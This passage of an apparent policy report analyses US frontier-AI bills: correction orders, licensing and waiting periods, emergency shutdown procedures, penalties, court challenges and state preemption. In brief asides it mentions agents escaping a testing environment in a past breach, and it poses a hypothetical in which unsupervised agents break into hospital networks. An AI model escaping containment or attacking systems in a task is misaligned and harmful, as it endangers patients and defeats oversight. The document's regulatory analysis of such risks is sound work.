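### Binding rules and correction orders

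The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". Besides raising the coverage thresholds and setting procedures, the Under Secretary may write rules on what a safety plan must contain, how evaluators get and keep their licenses, and which changes to a model or a plan are big enough to trigger new duties. The bill has no general clause authorizing other rules needed to carry out the law's purpose.

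The power over safety plans could still be broad, because a large developer must follow its published plan. The Under Secretary might require every plan to name a level of danger above which the company will not release a model. Developers would reply that the bill requires only information on how they make that decision, and a court would have to decide. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by specifying whether the rules may limit conduct.

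The bill's list of what a plan must cover includes protecting model weights from theft but not keeping agents inside a testing environment, the safeguard that failed in the Hugging Face breach. Kelley reported that Representative Subramanyam was seeking containment language, which would fill this gap.

A more serious omission is the power to issue a *correction order*, which would require a developer to fix a specified weakness by a deadline. Suppose a licensed evaluator tells a very large developer that its safeguards against biological weapons are inadequate. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the Under Secretary receives the findings and the evaluator's opinion. Even if the company has decided to do nothing, the bill gives the Under Secretary no clear power to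 make it act. One line calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but this seems to apply to the evaluators, since only they hold licenses.

The Attorney General could sue if the developer broke its own plan or skipped a required report. Otherwise the government would have to wait until the weakness became an imminent catastrophic risk, at which point the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model. Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent evaluation of AI, welcomed the bill in July but asked Congress for tools to make companies close such gaps earlier.

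Trahan's rewrite of the bill is the natural place for this power. She released a summary of her changes on 19 November, though Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that the full text was still to come. Workplace safety law offers a workable model. An Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspector cites an employer for a hazard and sets a date for fixing it, and the employer has 15 working days to contest the citation. An employer who contests in good faith normally doesn't have to fix the hazard until the case ends. That would be too lenient for a dangerous AI model, so Congress could instead keep the deadline running unless a judge paused it. The order should name the weakness and leave the remedy to the company, whose engineers usually know more about its model than the agency's.

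### Whether to require a license before release

All of these powers apply to a model that the developer is free to release. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for permission. The FRONTIER Act bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly statement of its ownership and paying a fee. This creates a register rather than a license, because the Under Secretary cannot reject a company that files correctly.

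The Sanders–Casar bill, which would halt advanced development, comes closest to requiring permission. Cantwell's plan for audits before release would amount to a license issued by auditors. Sunstein leaves open whether his commission should license models.

The main argument for licensing is that some mistakes are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can recall the copies. Licensing also gives companies a strong reason to produce evidence. Drug companies pay for large clinical trials mostly because they can't sell a drug without them, and an AI developer that needed approval would have the same reason to pay for thorough tests. Under emergency orders, the agency has to find the danger itself, probably with far fewer people than the developer has.

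In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying the *approval regulation* used for drugs would suit frontier AI poorly. Under approval regulation, the government requires a minimum of experiments and makes a license depend on the results. A drug is a fixed molecule, while a model changes whenever its developer retrains it or connects it to a new tool, so it is hard to say which product the agency has approved. Unlike drug regulators, AI regulators often don't know even roughly which harms to look for. A dangerous model can also harm people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Several companies may share responsibility for one AI product, for example when one trains the model and another turns it into an agent.

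Harm to outsiders makes approval harder to design, but it also strengthens the case for approval, since outsiders have not accepted the risk. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to licensing. They expect regulators to learn from lighter rules and better tests, which might make approval workable later.

Guha and colleagues argue, more practically, that an agency can't sensibly grant or refuse licenses without agreed standards for a safe model. They also worry that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds would spare most newcomers, so that concern matters less for a law limited to frontier models. The lack of standards is still a problem. If any jailbreak had been grounds for refusal, officials would have had to deny a license to every model on the market in 2026.

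Delay is expensive too. If the Example developer's new model would earn $200 million a month, a three-month review would cost it $600 million in revenue, more than the roughly $420 million it spent on training. That figure leaves out the losses to patients and scientists who would have used the model.

The Hugging Face breach is a strong argument against the usual license, which requires permission to release a model, because it comes too late to prevent an accident in testing. A license that could prevent one would have to cover internal testing, or even training, so the agency would have to judge a model before anyone knew what it could do.

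Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, licensing also carries a political danger. A president who wants to hurt a company through an emergency order has to get an official to sign one and give reasons. Under a licensing law, the official can simply not act on the company's application. The company would have to sue over the delay, and agencies usually have good excuses for delays.

A compulsory waiting period avoids much of this. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and officials who want to block it permanently usually have to persuade a judge. Congress could require the same for a new frontier model, with one notice before its first risky internal use and another before release. If the agency did nothing, the developer could go ahead.

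The FDA once worked in a similar way. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency objected. In 1960 and 1961 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly telling its maker that the application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Kelsey was right, but an official with a grudge could use the same tactic, so an AI law should let the agency restart the review period only once without a judge's approval. Making the voluntary 30-day preview in Trump's June executive order compulsory would be a smaller step than creating an FDA for AI.

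### Three ways to stop a dangerous model

Whatever Congress decides about licensing, the agency will need a way to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous. Suppose the FRONTIER Act has been law since 1 March 2027. On 1 October, the Example developer's engineers discover that agents running on its model, working unsupervised for a customer, have broken into the networks of several hospitals. The agents still have access and could disable equipment that more than 50 patients depend on. The company hesitates to shut down the model, which is its best product.

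**The Commerce Secretary's order.** The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue a *provisional order* on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary should normally give the company a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if there is no time, giving the reasons in writing. Information from the developer's own incident report, a hospital or government testers could prompt the order. A licensed evaluator would have to refer such a danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers must hire an evaluator.

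| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 October | Developer tells law enforcement |
| 4 October | Developer reports to Commerce; the Secretary issues a provisional order the same day |
| 7 October | Secretary notifies Congress |
| 14 October | Developer asks for a hearing |
| 13 November | Secretary rules on a hearing requested on the last day; issues a final order |
| 18 November | Provisional order would have lapsed without a final order |
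| 11 February 2028 | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The hearing takes place inside the Commerce Department, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence". Until there is a final order, a court may review the provisional one only on a constitutional claim. In this example the company would wait 40 days before a judge could consider whether the evidence justified the suspension. Filing a suit would not pause the final order, and the judge could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary could renew the order every 90 days, any number of times, with a new finding each time.

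The June 2026 suspension lasted 19 days, so the government could repeat it under this bill without having to defend the evidence in court. It would at least have to state a preliminary basis, tell Congress within three days and grant a hearing if the company asked for one. The company could also apply to have the order ended and get an answer within 14 days.

Before issuing a final order under the bill, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment that applies any methods the department has published for judging the risk. Because of a drafting flaw, a Secretary who has published no methods can skip the assessment. Congress should require the department to publish methods by a fixed date.

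The other flaw is in the clause meant to prevent a repeat of the June letter. It makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. As far as anyone knows, the June letter didn't claim such a risk. An administration could issue the same letter again, cite concerns about foreign access, and argue that the clause did not apply. To prevent this, Congress would have to limit export controls on models already on sale, which the national security agencies would probably resist.

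The AI Kill Switch Act gives the power to order a shutdown to the Department of Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity staff would probably already be helping the hospitals. The bill's exclusion for testing would not apply, because the break-in happened in ordinary use. The company would be covered if revenue from its older models counts toward the $500 million test. The bill's most useful feature is the requirement that companies be able to stop a system and cut off its users, because a shutdown order achieves little if the company has never worked out how to carry it out.

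However, Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. If a test had shown in September that the agents would attack hospitals, the Commerce Secretary could have acted under the FRONTIER Act, but Homeland Security probably could not have. The developer could normally challenge Homeland Security's shutdown order under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge pause an agency's order while the case goes on. The developer would therefore get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but a reckless developer might use the same route to try to keep a dangerous model running.

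**A judge's order.** Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to go to a federal judge first, but under the ordinary rules of the federal courts, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even before hearing from the company. If the judge signed one on 4 October, it would last up to 14 days, and the judge could extend it once, to 1 November, without the company's consent. A longer order would need a hearing, and the company could appeal it.

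The draft would work well in the hospital case, because the break-ins left evidence that a judge can understand. It would work less well for a warning based on classified intelligence or a disputed test. A judge with no technical staff might well refuse to shut down a product worth billions on the word of two experts if the company's four experts disagreed with them.

Congress could let an official act quickly but require a judge's approval soon afterward, as surveillance law already does. In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent but must apply to a special court within seven days. An AI law could let the Secretary suspend a model at once, with the order expiring after seven days unless a judge extended it. The Example developer would then be in court by 11 October instead of mid-November, and the hospitals would be just as safe in the meantime.

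Like the three proposals, this arrangement would still leave the first move to an official whom the president can fire.

### Penalties

A company will obey an order only if disobedience costs more. The FRONTIER Act sets these maximum penalties:

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Who can sue or prosecute |
|---|---|---|
| No current ownership statement | $10,000 a day | US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general |
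| Breaking the rules on safety plans, audits, reports or independent evaluation | $1 million per violation per day | US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general |
| Breaking an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | US Attorney General |
| Willfully breaking an emergency order, or directing others to | $1 million fine and 10 years in prison | Federal prosecutors |

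The prison term is probably the most effective of these, because a chief executive who might risk the company's money is much less likely to risk ten years in prison to keep a model online for another week.

The daily fines weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A year of ignoring the rule on safety plans could cost $365 million, which is about 4.6 percent of the Example developer's revenue but less than 0.4 percent for a company with $100 billion in revenue. The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, which would be $240 million for the Example developer and $3 billion for the larger company. A fine based on revenue makes more sense for an industry whose leaders earn far more than their smaller rivals. The minimum daily fine in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would stop a friendly administration from settling for a token sum,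 but it could be harsh on a small developer that made an honest mistake.

To impose any of these fines, the Commerce Secretary or the Under Secretary would have to ask the Justice Department to sue, and it might have other priorities or instructions from the White House. The bill addresses this problem mainly by letting state attorneys general who sign up to receive reports bring their own cases over safety plans, audits and evaluations. But if the US Attorney General later sues over the same violations, the state's case stops until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a weak suit and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the state continue its case alongside the federal one, or at least object to the settlement before a judge approves it.

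## Drafting powers that survive in court and fit with state law

A company that faces a costly rule, order or fine will usually challenge it in court, and the big AI developers can afford excellent lawyers. Most of their arguments are predictable. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to act on vaguely worded statutes and to fine companies without a jury, and developers can also raise older objections about free speech, trade secrets and searches. Congress can address most of these arguments in the text of the law. It also has to decide what happens to state laws on frontier models, and an unclear answer would lead to more lawsuits.

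### Vague grants of power

From 1984 to 2024, judges accepted an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If a statute said only that "the agency may ensure that AI is safe", a judge would decide what "safe" requires. Under the ruling, Congress can still give an agency some discretion by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly.

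The FRONTIER Act makes too little use of this option. Licensed evaluators would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Act does not direct the Under Secretary to define "benefits", so a court might have to decide whether the developer's profits count.

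The US House text also contains a clerical error. It defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered, not lettered. The drafters clearly meant the twelfth definition, and courts usually correct such errors, but Congress should fix this one so that companies can't argue that the law covers nobody.

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of great economic or political importance must also have clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push power companies from coal to cleaner sources. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Court held six to three that a 1977 emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs. Only Roberts,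 Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine, while the other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would probably pass this test, since the bill plainly lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Its power to set "minimum requirements" for safety plans is more open to legal challenge, because developers could argue that any rule against releasing a dangerous model is a hidden licensing system. If Congress wants the agency to have the power to block releases through its rules, the statute should say that the agency "may prohibit" them.

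Even a clear grant of power can be too broad. Because the Constitution gives the power to legislate to Congress, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one only in 1935, and it declined to do so again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned charges that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects from telephone companies to subsidize service in poor and rural areas. The statute called for "sufficient" funding, which Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, read as setting both a minimum and a maximum. Three justices dissented. A grant that says an agency "may ensure that AI is safe" sets no maximum and does not name the harms or companies involved. Congress can fix this by naming the harm, listing what the agency must weigh, and telling it to require no more than necessary.

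In the same case, the Court allowed a private company to calculate the telephone charges because the FCC makes the final decision. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for relying on licensed evaluators while Commerce writes the licensing criteria and steps in only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The arrangement is probably constitutional, partly because nothing clearly forces a developer to follow an evaluator's advice. If Trahan's rewrite made that advice binding, a developer could object that a private firm was regulating it. Correction orders should therefore come from the agency, after it has reviewed the evidence itself.

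### Penalties without a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not use its own judges to fine a hedge fund manager for securities fraud, because the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury. The decision left an exception for some kinds of regulation, but its boundaries are unclear, so an AI agency shouldn't rely on it to impose fines.

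The follow-up was *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026. The FCC had ordered AT&T and Verizon to pay tens of millions of dollars each for mishandling customers' location data. According to Constitutional Law Reporter, one appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because the agency had found the facts and "levied punishment" without a jury, while another upheld Verizon's because the Justice Department would still have to sue for the money. The Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that an agency may decide liability and set a penalty by itself if the company owes nothing until a jury has heard the case from the beginning.

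The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by having the US Attorney General or state attorneys general sue for every fine, but the agency has to wait for them to act. Congress could let the agency publish a finding and a proposed penalty before any suit. Many companies would probably pay to end the matter, and the finding would be on record even if the Justice Department did nothing. Justice Thomas, dissenting in *AT&T*, complained that the carriers had paid because the FCC's orders told them to. An AI statute should require each penalty notice to state that the company may refuse to pay and wait for a trial.

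A more serious defect in the bill is that no court may review a provisional emergency order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a constitutional claim. Suppose the Example developer ignored a provisional order for three days, and the order expired after 45 days without a final order. The government could sue for up to $30 million, and the company apparently could not argue in its defense that the order had been unlawful. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let Congress bar such a defense to charges of breaking wartime price controls, but those defendants had had another way to challenge the controls in court, which the developer might never have. Congress should let a company raise the defense whenever no court has reviewed the order.

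On the same day as *AT&T*, the Court made it easier for the SEC to take back illegal profits. JURIST's *US Supreme Court clarifies agency powers in pair of new rulings* (2026) describes the case of Ongkaruck Sripetch, a penny-stock trader who resisted a demand for $4.1 million because his victims had not shown a measurable loss. The Court held that his gain was the right measure. This rule would suit AI law well, since a company that skips a safety test may profit from an early release without hurting anybody. If the Example developer released its model three months early and made $50 million a month in profit, a court could order it to give up $150 million. Congress would have to authorize the remedy in the AI statute and say where the money goes when there are no victims to repay.

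### Models, licenses and free speech

Developers may also argue that the First Amendment protects their models. Federal appeals courts accepted around 2000 that computer code can be speech, but *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) still upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the software did. Model weights are further from ordinary speech because people don't write them and can't read them, though publishing them somewhat resembles publishing a book. A model's outputs look more like speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether weights or outputs are speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide that a chatbot's output was speech.

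If a model is speech, a license to release it could be a *prior restraint*, a government barrier to speech before it happens. Courts nearly always strike these down. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, shows how to draft around the problem. The Court required the censor to decide quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. A waiting period would come close to meeting those conditions if the developer could release its model at the end unless the agency persuaded a judge to block it. A licensing system that lets officials block a release by failing to act would not meet them. The law should also target what a model can do. The FRONTIER Act's definition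 of catastrophic risk does this fairly well, because it covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and not the opinions a model expresses.

Retaliation is a different free speech problem. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their power over companies to punish a group for its views. The FRONTIER Act's exception for constitutional claims covers a claim that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional, but it may not cover a claim that a particular order punished a developer for criticizing the president. Courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but the bill should state that the exception covers constitutional challenges to individual orders as well as to the law.

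Disclosure duties are easier to defend. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has been able to make businesses publish uncontroversial facts about their products if the duty is reasonable. It has much less power to make them publish opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law because it made social media companies report how they defined terms such as hate speech and extremism. In March 2026, a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

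The FRONTIER Act's required reports fall between these cases. A test score is a fact, but a company's judgment of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion, and an alarming one. Congress would reduce the legal risk by making companies publish their test results, methods and policies, but send their predictions to the agency in confidence.

### Trade secrets and inspections

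*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on trade secrets submitted to a regulator. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data in order to sell its pesticides, and objected when the agency used the data to judge competitors' products and planned to publish some of it. The Court held that trade secrets are property, and that breaking a government promise to keep them confidential could be a taking that required compensation. There was no taking if the company had submitted the data knowing that the agency might use or disclose it.

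Drafters should therefore promise developers only as much secrecy as the agency will keep, and do so before developers submit any documents. Data that developers have already given CAISI under voluntary agreements needs separate treatment if those agreements promised confidentiality, as they probably did. It is also unclear how far *Monsanto* reaches. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that permission to sell an ordinary product, in that case raisins, is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that pesticides are dangerous. Congress could help its case by explaining in the statute why frontier models are more like pesticides than ordinary products.

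The FRONTIER Act protects confidential information unevenly. It exempts evaluators' reports on the largest developers from public records requests, but not the incident reports and unredacted safety plans of a company like the Example developer. Those would depend on the general exemption for trade secrets. State attorneys general could also receive incident reports, and the bill doesn't shield those copies from state public records laws. The bill also contradicts itself on audits, because one clause gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publication, while another grants access only to the redacted audit.

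If Congress adds the inspection power that the bill lacks, the Fourth Amendment will apply to it. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court noted that it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Congress should not assume that AI will be the fifth. The warrant is easy to get, because the agency only has to show a judge that it chose the company under a neutral plan, such as a yearly visit to every large developer. For records, a subpoena is enough if the company can ask a judge to review it before handing anything over. Congress should also bar companies from deleting logs in the meantime.

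### A clause that answers the objections

Rewriting "the agency may ensure that AI is safe" to meet all these objections might produce the following.

| Text of the law | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| The agency shall by rule require large frontier developers to maintain safeguards against catastrophic risk in training, using and releasing frontier models. | No intelligible principle |
| A rule may prohibit a developer from using or releasing a model until the safeguards are in place. | Major questions |
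| The agency shall define "safeguards" and require those reasonably necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, and no more, after weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost and the benefits lost. | *Loper Bright* and unlimited discretion |
| The agency may consider an independent evaluator's findings but shall decide each matter itself. | Power in private hands |
| No rule or order may depend on the opinions a model expresses or its developer holds. | Free speech |
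| The agency may propose a penalty, which the developer need not pay until a court enters judgment after any jury trial it requests. | *Jarkesy* |
| The agency may obtain records by subpoena and inspect with consent or a warrant. It shall keep trade secrets confidential except as its published rules allow. | Searches and takings |

The provision in the second row would be the hardest to pass. Legislators often reach agreement by using a vague word that each side can interpret in its own way, but after the Court's recent decisions, a judge may read that word against the agency. If Congress can't agree to write "may prohibit", it probably hasn't agreed to give the agency that power.

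### What the states already require

A federal law will join state laws on the same subject, including laws in three states written specifically for frontier models. California and New York put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so both states' laws cover the Example developer.

| State law | Duties begin | Main duties on large developers |
|---|---|---|
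| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, file an ownership statement with a new state office |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |

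DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, and that the June federal draft borrowed heavily from all three states' laws. A fourth state, Virginia, has a law on independent evaluators, but so far it only requires officials to study them.

Utah nearly joined this group. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. It passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died there. Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary and plans to reintroduce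 the bill. More states may follow, since the Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Five ways to treat state law

Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case, that Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. But Congress can give companies a federal right to be free of certain state duties, and courts would probably read a clause beginning "no State may" as granting that right. The president cannot displace state law on his own.

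| Approach | Effect on state frontier laws | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly. The Justice Department challenges state AI laws, and states with "onerous" ones lose some federal broadband money | Until a president revokes it |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocks state rules on how developers build models | Three years unless Congress renews it |
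| FRONTIER Act as introduced, July 2026 | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reporting | No limit |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Displaces certain state laws | Not publicly reported |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Floor, with stricter state laws left standing | Full text not yet released |

The executive order has had more effect than its legal force would suggest. Colorado rewrote its broad 2024 AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that the FTC proposed a policy statement in July under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC has the stronger argument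 about the policy statement, because after *Loper Bright* a judge would owe the agency's opinion no deference.

The June draft would have blocked more state law than the FRONTIER Act, but for less time. Saxena reports that the draft would have blocked California's training data law and part of the state's law on labeling AI content, as well as the frontier laws. The draft's own safety duties would also have ended after three years, according to DLA Piper. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no time limit, though some speakers still attribute the three-year limit to it.

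That bill's ceiling has at least three drafting problems. One is the word "new": states may not adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. Lori Trahan's office said in July that the clause was aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. But if Congress enacted it on 1 March 2027, California's duties would be 14 months old. A judge reading "new" in its ordinary sense might well leave California's law standing and strike down Illinois's audits, which would not have started.

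The ceiling also has no delayed start date, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety plans. If the clause works as its sponsors intended, the Example developer would not have to publish a safety plan between March 2027 and March 2028, although California requires one today.

The ceiling on state incident reporting rules is also wider than the federal duty, because it covers incidents involving any AI model, not just frontier models. The Example developer's rival, whose model took exactly 10^26 operations, would have no federal duty to report an escape, and no state could impose one. To fix these problems, Congress should name the state laws it means to displace, let each state duty lapse only when the matching federal duty starts, and leave states free to regulate any developer that the federal law does not cover.

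Whistleblower protection would probably survive the ceiling, because the clause covers disclosures by developers and does not mention their employees. This matters because the federal bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### Uniform rules or stricter states

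The best argument for uniform rules is that a frontier model is a single product. A developer can't train one version for California and another for Texas, so the strictest state's rules end up applying to everyone, including people who can't vote there. States also lack the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model helps with weapons. During an emergency, overlapping duties could distract the people trying to contain it. After the attack on the hospitals, the Example developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours, Commerce and New York within 72 hours, and California within 15 days, using a different form for each.

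*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December. Fiefia wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud but thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting rules are hardest on small companies. He gave the example of online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to perform them.

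That complaint is reasonable for state technology laws in general but weak for frontier models. According to Broadband Breakfast, his association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Only three states regulate frontier models specifically, their laws are similar, and their main duties fall on companies that can easily afford lawyers.

However, the state laws are the only binding American safety rules written for frontier models. A ceiling would replace them with federal rules that an agency still has to write, under a president who opposes binding rules and can dismiss the people writing them, whereas state attorneys general do not work for him. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court to attack other state measures. At the December debate, Fiefia called three years "a lifetime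 in AI". Some conservatives also oppose preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". In commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock thought the June draft was the best federal framework so far but would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause.

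The case for letting states be stricter is stronger for now, mostly because no federal agency has shown that it can do the job. A federal floor still needs careful drafting, since someone has to decide which law is "more protective". The federal medical privacy rules use a similar test, comparing state and federal law provision by provision. That would work for deadlines: New York's 72 hours matches the federal figure, which would replace California's 15 days. The test works less well where safety conflicts with openness. If a state made developers publish test details that federal law lets them redact, the public would learn more, but the details might also help an attacker. Congress should settle that case by allowing the same security redactions everywhere. It could also have all the governments accept one incident report on one form, which would remove much of the industry's practical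 complaint without weakening any state's rules.

Trahan may still have to offer a ceiling, because any bill needs at least four Republican votes in the Senate. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption will take a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. One possible compromise is a conditional ceiling. State duties would lapse only after the federal rules were in force and the agency had completed, say, its first full round of inspections, and they would revive if it missed a later round. A president who left the agency idle to protect the industry would then bring the state laws back.

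## Setting the legal test for safety

A statute that lets an agency block a model must also define the grounds for blocking it. This legal test involves four choices, which people often confuse. Congress must decide what someone has to show, such as that a model is dangerous or that its benefits outweigh its risks. It must also decide whether the agency or the developer has to show it. The side with this *burden of proof* loses if the evidence is insufficient. The *evidentiary standard* determines how convincing the proof must be, and the *standard of judicial review* determines how closely a court checks the agency's decision.

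Suppose a test suggests that a developer's new model could help someone make a biological weapon. An agency that must prove the danger might have to allow the model to be sold, while the same evidence might keep it off the market if the company must prove safety. In most civil cases, the side with the burden of proof must show that its claim is more likely true than not, a standard called *preponderance of the evidence*. Some claims need "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction needs proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If the company challenged the agency's decision in court, the judge might weigh the test results afresh or ask only whether the agency's reading of them was reasonable.

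Copying a familiar legal phrase doesn't settle how much proof a law requires, because the same phrase can mean different things. In drug law, "substantial evidence" means the strong proof a company needs before it can sell a drug, but when a court reviews an agency's findings, it means only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept them.

### How other regulators test safety

| Product | Legal test | Who bears the burden |
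|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Adequate tests of safety, and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" studies | Drug company |
| Nuclear plants | "Reasonable assurance" of adequate protection for the public | Company that wants to run the plant |
| Airliners | Catastrophic system failures are "extremely improbable", about one in a billion flight hours | Manufacturer |
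| Chemicals already on sale | "Unreasonable risk" to health or the environment | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |

The drug test works because the FDA and the companies agree on what a good experiment looks like. FDA rules call for a clear question, a comparison group and a way of assigning patients that limits bias. The agency traditionally expected two successful trials. By convention, each has at most a 2.5 percent chance of making a useless drug look helpful, so the chance that a useless drug passes both is at most 0.025 × 0.025, or one in 1,600. AI has no equivalent test for catastrophes, because nobody can run a trial that exposes one half of the world to a dangerous model and not the other. Controlled experiments could still answer smaller questions, such as whether beginners who use a model do better at a laboratory task than beginners who use only the internet.

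The legal test for nuclear safety, "reasonable assurance," has no numerical threshold. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that it does not mean proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has declined to define it as 95 percent confidence. Detailed rules make the test specific. A plant must withstand a list of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe, and engineers estimate the chance of rarer accidents by tracing the failures that would lead to them. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives nuclear power as an example of an industry that does this regularly, and warns that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. Congress could adopt the same test for AI now, but the regulator would have no comparable list of accidents to use in applying it.

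Aviation regulators based their limit on catastrophic failures on accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that tenth equally among them, which limited each to one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't test for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), so it multiplies the failure rates of separate systems instead. Two systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours should both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, if nothing can disable both at once. AI safeguards often lack that independence, since one prompt may get past both a model's training and the filter that checks its answers.

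For software, aviation regulators require a disciplined development process that gets stricter as the consequences of failure get worse. They don't apply the one-in-a-billion figure to software mistakes because they can't reliably estimate how often those occur. Requiring such a process is probably the most useful thing an AI regulator could copy from aviation.

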